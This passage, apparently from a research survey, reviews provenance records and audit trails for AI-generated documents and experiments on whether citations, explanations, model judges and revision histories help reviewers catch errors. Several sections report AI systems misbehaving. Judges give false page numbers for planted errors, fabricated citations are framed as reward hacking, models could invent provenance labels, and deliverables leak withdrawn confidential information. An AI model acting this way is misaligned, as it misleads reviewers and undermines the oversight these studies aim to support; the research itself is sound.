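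In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, such as a summary. In a claim record, the employee's words may appear in the source text, the claim, the old wording in the revision record and other claims based on that claim. The dependency links that help a company withdraw a conclusion can also help it find these copies. After the deletion, an auditor can no longer check whether the source supports the claim, so the field should record that the company erased the source and when.

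### Withdrawn information in the finished text

Revision can expose information that someone meant to remove. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, September 2026) studies *deliverables*, which are replies that a user intends to pass on to someone else. A *revision trace* is a statement in the deliverable that the model removed, excluded or replaced something. For example, an analyst might ask a model to take a confidential forecast out of the note on Example Corp, and the model might add to the note, "I removed the forecast of $4.6 billion as requested."

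Zhang and colleagues measured two rates. The *trace rate* is the share of deliverables with at least one revision trace, even one as vague as "I removed that one." The *recovery rate* is the share from which a reader can work out what the user withdrew by reading only the deliverable.

In public collections of real conversations, the trace rate was 8.8% across 26,753 revision requests. In the largest collection, it was 36.8% when the user withdrew something and 5.4% when the user replaced something. These conversations don't show how often users forwarded the replies.

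Zhang and colleagues gave six models 100 tasks in which the user withdrew an item before the text went to someone else. In the "agent" setting, the models had files to search instead of a conversation containing all the material.

| | Conversation | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trace rate, whole reply | 56.9% | 50.3% |
| Trace rate, main text only | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Recovery rate, whole reply | 13.7% | 13.4% |

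Most traces were in the remarks before or after the main text, so a user who copies only the document avoids most of them. Even when warned that the user would forward its whole reply, the model left traces in 36.4% of deliverables. Deleting the sentences with traces worked much better, reducing the recoverable items in the affected deliverables from 303 to 24. Deleting unrelated sentences of similar length left 293.

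Telling a model to leave something out can apparently be enough to make the model mention it. In a matched comparison, the trace rate was 35.6% when the user had asked from the start to leave an item out and 64.6% when the user withdrew it, so withdrawal doesn't explain every trace.

A revision record contains withdrawn information by design, so a company should keep it separate from the document and give fewer people access to it. If the company sends a provenance record with the document, it should first remove the history of any claim it withdrew for confidentiality.

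### Commercial secrets

A log can also reveal a company's plans, clients and methods. If an investment firm's system searches for Example Corp's debts 40 times in one afternoon, the list of searches alone could suggest a possible takeover. If a publisher's licence doesn't allow copies of a source text, the log can hold a hash instead. The hash proves which version the system used, but the auditor has to obtain the document elsewhere.

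Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their encryption partly to let a company show an auditor some events without exposing the rest. For example, the company can hand over the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can confirm that those three belong to the published batch. Each event's time and tool name remain readable, however. The protection also depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

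They also leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. An auditor would therefore see what the agent proposed and did, but not the reasons the model gave.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. A system that writes notes about companies would probably not count as high-risk.

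As of December 2026, this duty doesn't yet apply. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the obligations for standalone high-risk systems that moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

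An event log can record much less than the provenance of claims. A credit system could log that it retrieved an applicant's file at 14:02 and produced a report at 14:03 without linking any statement in the report to a line in the file. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 also doesn't prescribe hash chains or other cryptographic protection. Financial firms may need more protection because separate EU rules, quoted by Arslan, call for them to guard logs "against tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access".

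### Proposed formats

No standard format exists for claim-level records of AI output. W3C's PROV is a finished standard, but it has no relation for recording that a source supports a claim. The newer proposals come from individuals or small research groups.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a set of events to record over a language model's life and a design in which small programs send these events to an append-only store. It also provides open-source software that implements the design. Nakrani based AuditWeave partly on this work and extended it to data processing.

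AuditWeave has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation, which is a person's approval. Each event links to the ones it depends on. For the revenue claim, an auditor could start from the analyst's approval and follow the links back through the claim, the model run and the search to the filing. The links show the dependencies the software recorded, so they don't prove that the model used the filing. Nakrani, an independent researcher, offers AuditWeave as free, open-source software and doesn't claim that using it satisfies any regulation.

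*Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a label for each assertion. The label identifies the words it applies to and the kind of source that confirmed them, and can also include an identifier and time for the check. The kind of source must come from a fixed list, which includes file contents, text searches and code repository history. Another label, "unverified-inference", marks an assertion that no source on the list has confirmed, and would suit a claim from parametric memory well.

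The list seems designed for software development and has no entry for an ordinary web page. Morrison also suggests requiring at least two different kinds of source to confirm an assertion before accepting it for internal use. This is a poor test of independence, because reading a filing and searching the same filing would count as two kinds, while reading two companies' separate filings would count as one.

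The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF hasn't adopted or endorsed the draft, which expires on 10 February 2027 unless someone renews it. The format doesn't tie a label to a real check, so a model could invent a label. Morrison therefore tells recipients not to treat a label as evidence, and requires them to repeat the check before counting it towards a decision that affects others.

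## Whether provenance helps people and automated judges catch errors

A provenance record can't correct anything by itself. Someone has to look at it, notice a problem and act. Suppose the note on Example Corp presents third-quarter revenue as the fourth-quarter figure and links to the company's filing. The link could affect four outcomes:

- *Trust* is how reliable the reader thinks the note is.
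- *Checking* is whether the reader opens the filing.
- *Detection* is whether the reader notices that the figure belongs to another quarter.
- *Decision quality* is whether the reader ends up using the right figure.

A link could raise trust without improving the other three outcomes, and a reader who trusts the note more may check it less. Few experiments measure all four. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using advice from AI or other automated systems. All 18 examine whether people relied on the advice, but only six examine whether they verified it and only two whether they doubted it.

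### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and had no citations, one citation or five. For some participants, the citations were the top Google results for the answer, while others received random links taken from other people's questions.

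Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. With adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that relevant citations raise trust, but only weak evidence for their conclusion that random citations do too. Their estimates imply that random citations raise trust by only about 0.13 points over no citations, which is not much larger than the standard error of about 0.09 on each estimate. They also treated each participant's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust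 was misplaced.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US chatbot users a screenshot of one conversation. It was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The screenshot included source icons, a sign of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither.

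Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale and wrong answers at 3.63, although the wrong answers included a starting dose five times too high. Screenshots with only source icons were rated most accurate on average, at 3.79, but no condition differed significantly from any other after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the icons and confidence signs no longer affected trust.

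The experiment used screenshots, so readers couldn't open the sources. It found that the appearance of a source had very little effect on their impressions, but it didn't test whether reading a source helps.

### How often people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, and they did so for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one this way, and people shown five citations were more likely to do so than people shown one. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked answers they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

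Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students used references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems whose references the researchers had rated as poor. The sample is too small to rank the systems, but these students rarely used the references even though they were explicitly asked to assess accuracy.

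*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from conversations outside the laboratory, each with the user's next message. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply, 31.9% mentioned research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because only about two-thirds of the detected phrases in a hand-checked sample referred to an authority, and the public records had lost some of the sources that users saw.

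Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. In the top tenth of longer conversations, they did so in more than 70% of their replies. The records don't include clicks, so some users who simply continued may have checked a source elsewhere.

The table compares these rates with the rate from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025).

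| Study | What counts as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering over or clicking a reference | Under 25% on each system |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking for evidence or disputing the answer | 28.7% of relevant replies |

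People varied widely around these averages. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one in all four tasks that offered sources.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified answers. That is compatible with low checking rates, since someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they verify "sometimes". But self-reports may also be too favourable. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 86.7% of respondents said they verified citations, while 41.5% admitted to risky practices.

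Effort seems to be one reason people don't check. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users. One said they would click a source, but probably not when in a rush. Another had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Participants preferred excerpts from the source to bare links because excerpts are easier to compare with the answer.

### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

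Kim and colleagues measured how people responded to right and wrong answers from an AI. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water.

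| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant, although the 6-point increase alone was not. Overall accuracy in the last column is the average for right and wrong answers.

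The sources helped, but participants who had them still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, participants gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. Some of this difference may arise because more careful people click more often. Participants who clicked were still wrong most of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, perhaps because the relevant fact was hard to find on the page.

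Some of Theta's wrong explanations included the information needed to correct them. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

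In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to an audit. They had 162 people check 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third had a model's explanation of the answer.

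The researchers told the model to justify each answer, including wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. Participants expected an independent check because their instructions described the explanation as coming from a different AI that would assess the answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
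| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Correct answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |

The last two rows are calculations from the rows above them. Accepting a correct answer raises both the acceptance rate and accuracy, while accepting a wrong answer raises acceptance and lowers accuracy. With 30% of answers wrong, this gives

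share of wrong answers caught = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

For the group with explanations, that is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.40. Irons and colleagues report that detection of wrong answers was 1.18 standard deviations worse with explanations than with the full article, and 1.78 worse than with the paragraphs, both very large differences.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were correct and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. If 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 92% with explanations, 89% with the article and 84% with the paragraphs. Explanations would then have scored highest, although people using them would still have missed six in ten errors. An organisation evaluating a review tool should therefore measure how many planted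 errors reviewers catch, separately from how many of their decisions are right.

People who used the paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. The group with paragraphs was also less accurate than the group with the full article, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

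### Why the studies seem to disagree

Ding and colleagues found that citations raise trust regardless of quality, while Kim and colleagues found that sources help people reject wrong answers. Much of this difference comes from the choice of measure. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4. Agreement with Theta nevertheless fell by 10 points in the same tasks, so the sources helped participants even though the ratings alone would suggest that they were misled.

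The studies also differ in whether people used the sources. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues could not use them, and a check in the experiment by Ding and colleagues meant only looking at a web address. Irons and colleagues excluded results from participants who had barely opened the supporting material, so their study shows how well people judge evidence once they look at it. Their detection rates for the article and the paragraphs would be much lower in a workplace where most reviewers never open the source.

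The form of the evidence affects how much effort checking takes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, tasks took an average of 2.1 minutes when people clicked a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. The paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues cut the time per judgment by more than a quarter without a significant loss of accuracy. Both experiments fit the suggestion by Blanchard and colleagues that sources reduce the effort of verification, whereas explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

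Opening a source exposes an error only if the source disagrees with the answer or clearly lacks the claim. The articles used by Irons and colleagues contradicted the wrong answers, and 45 participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote that they had overruled Theta when its sources disagreed with it. Post-rationalised citations often reveal no such problem because the model chose them to match its claim. Van Dort and Heuss warn that such citations can create an "illusion of verifiability". Many citations in real products also fail to support their claims, so these experiments, which used carefully selected sources, may overstate how much ordinary citations help.

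### What can sway a model judge

A company can give every claim and its source to a model judge instead of relying on readers to open the sources. The judge may still respond to cues unrelated to whether the source supports the claim.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a simple test for *authority bias* in automated judges. The judge chooses between two answers, then chooses again after the researchers add an invented citation to the worse one. The citation adds no evidence, so an unbiased judge should make the same choice both times. A company can run this test on its own judge before relying on it.

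*The Silent Judge* (2025) tests labels similar to the fields of a provenance record. It reports that judges favoured answers labelled as human work over those labelled as a model's, and both over answers of unknown origin. They also favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. On the LitBench dataset, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. A judge that checks whether a filing supports the revenue claim therefore shouldn't see who drafted or approved the claim, but it does need dates that affect the meaning, such as the quarter and the version of the filing.

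A judge may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the source. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests this by replacing the correct reference answer with another and telling judges to grade against the replacement. Even strong judges often failed to follow the replacement when it conflicted with their training. If Example Corp restates its revenue, a judge trained on the original figure of $4.2 billion might reject a claim of $4.0 billion that the amended filing supports. However, the replacement answers could look implausible, and a judge might follow a realistic correction more readily.

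Model judges can also invent evidence for their verdicts. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information from ten documents and asked a model to review it. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted all 40 cells with swapped contents and cited page numbers for them. It accepted three of four unrelated pieces of text and gave false page numbers for two. A human reviewer who saw those page numbers might reasonably assume that the model had found the information there.

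Judges do better when the task is to decide whether a reference exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with one person's labels for 150 citations. The judge caught 78.1% of the 73 fabricated citations, and 78.1% of those it flagged were fabricated. Adjusted for how the researchers selected the sample, its accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for a baseline method. At these rates, a company could use the judge to pick references for a person to check, but shouldn't let it delete references automatically.

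### Verified quotations and opposing arguments

Software can remove one source of error by confirming that a quotation is real. Researchers use this in *debates*, where two models argue for different answers and a judge who hasn't read the source text picks a winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), ordinary code standardises the quotations and the source text, then marks exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adapts this system and tells the judge not to trust unverified quotations.

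This protects the judge from invented quotations, but a debater could still accurately quote Example Corp's third-quarter revenue in an argument about the fourth quarter. The judge would then depend on the other debater to point out the mistake.

An opposing argument can help people as well as models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AIs, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a discussion with a single AI that argued for one side. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotations or sources, because the debate also added a second argument. It is consistent with the result from Irons and colleagues, where a one-sided explanation made people worse at finding errors. A review tool could therefore show contradicting passages from the retrieval log beside the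 cited one.

Even when quotations are verified, a judge can still copy or summarise evidence wrongly before it reaches a verdict. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents a model that reviews scientific papers and links each criticism to entries in an evidence log. Two people audited 120 criticisms and the 172 log entries those criticisms cited. The log supported 98.3% of the criticisms, but only 87.2% of the entries accurately reflected the paper under review. 84.2% of the criticisms passed both tests.

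A person who checked the criticisms only against the log would therefore have found about 2% of them faulty, but about 16% actually were. A common cause was the model reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table. Each log entry should link to the original cell or passage so that a reviewer can check the source directly instead of relying on the model's summary.

Asking a judge to write down more evidence doesn't reliably improve its verdicts. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tests two small models that review an AI agent's proposals and can recommend alternatives. Each reviewer had to copy the total loss of its recommended alternative into its verdict (a lower loss is better). Across 288 cases, the number of exactly correct verdicts fell from 23 to 17 for the Qwen model and rose from 24 to 34 for the Mistral model. The longer verdict format also led the Mistral model to give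 38 answers that the software couldn't parse.

### Reviewers with the full history

No published trial appears to have compared how many errors reviewers catch when one group sees a text with its claim-by-claim revision history and another sees the text alone. The closest is an experiment by Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) in *DiscoveryAgent*. Their system carries out long research projects and saves every question, report and version of the code. A separate model, the *audit agent*, can search this record, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

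The researchers planted errors in the work and asked people to review it. Some reviewers could use the audit agent, while others had only the paper and code. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high with the audit agent, and Queen and colleagues report that scientists who worked with it found 14 times as many valid errors. These ratios are large partly because reviewers without the agent did poorly. A share can't exceed 100%, so at most 11% of their findings can have matched a planted error.

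The experiment also can't separate the effects of the record and the audit agent, because reviewers received both together. In a different test, an auditing model working from the records scored 96.5% for finding planted errors, on a measure that combines how many errors it caught with how many of its reports were right. Reviewers with the audit agent may therefore have done better mainly because a capable model pointed them to the errors, and they might have found little if they had had to read the record themselves.

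The record helped the researchers correct an error after audit agents had found it. The agents discovered that the system had used test data while developing a model, which can make the model look better than it is. The researchers used the record to find the round of work where this had happened, then restored an earlier version and repeated the affected research.

Other projects that record histories have studied different questions. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, presents Reactant, which records each request to an AI editor and links the old words to the new ones. Xiao describes how three colleagues used it over four months, including to ask questions about a document's history. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) reports interviews and observations from writers who could see which parts of their text came from a model. Neither study measured whether reviewers caught more errors. Kumar,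 Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, built a ledger that tracks how claims depend on evidence, but they ran no human study and say that all their questions about human audits "remain open".

Revision histories may plausibly still help reviewers notice deleted information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Individual reviewers found between 30 and 71 errors. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A reviewer with only the final text can't see what was removed. A revision history would show the deleted sentence, although a reviewer might still overlook it among hundreds of harmless edits. Litvak didn't test whether revision histories help, and the experiment didn't measure false alarms.

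The studies of citations suggest that reviewers probably won't open a revision history often if doing so takes much effort, and that a short comparison of the old and new claim is likely to be more useful than a link to a long log. A model's explanation of why it made an edit could make reviewers less critical, as the explanations did in the study by Irons and colleagues. Reviewers who say that a history makes them more confident may not be catching more errors.

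But the size of any benefit from citations can't be used to predict the benefit of revision histories, because a source can confirm or contradict a claim, whereas a history shows only that someone changed it. Also, most of these experiments used members of the public or students with little reason to care about the answers. Professional auditors might check far more often, or they might learn to trust a system that is usually right.

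Histories could also bias reviewers. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that people gave essays and stories lower ratings when they learned that an AI had helped write them, especially if it had generated content. Reviewers who see an AI's edits might therefore reject more claims, including correct ones. If a trial counted only the errors they caught, this general suspicion would look like better judgment.

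Incomplete records are another risk. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, removing 5% of the links between claims and evidence left in use 17.2% of the statements that should have been withdrawn. A trial with perfect records would not measure the harm from these gaps, particularly if reviewers assume a claim without a warning is safe.

A useful trial would randomly assign professional reviewers to four conditions: text alone, text with its history, text with an AI auditor, or text with both. The AI auditor would see the history only in the last condition. The text would contain several kinds of planted errors, including deleted caveats and claims that an edit had made too strong, along with many correct claims and legitimate edits. Some histories would have missing entries. Researchers would record whether reviewers opened the history, how many errors they caught, how many correct claims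 they rejected and how long they took.
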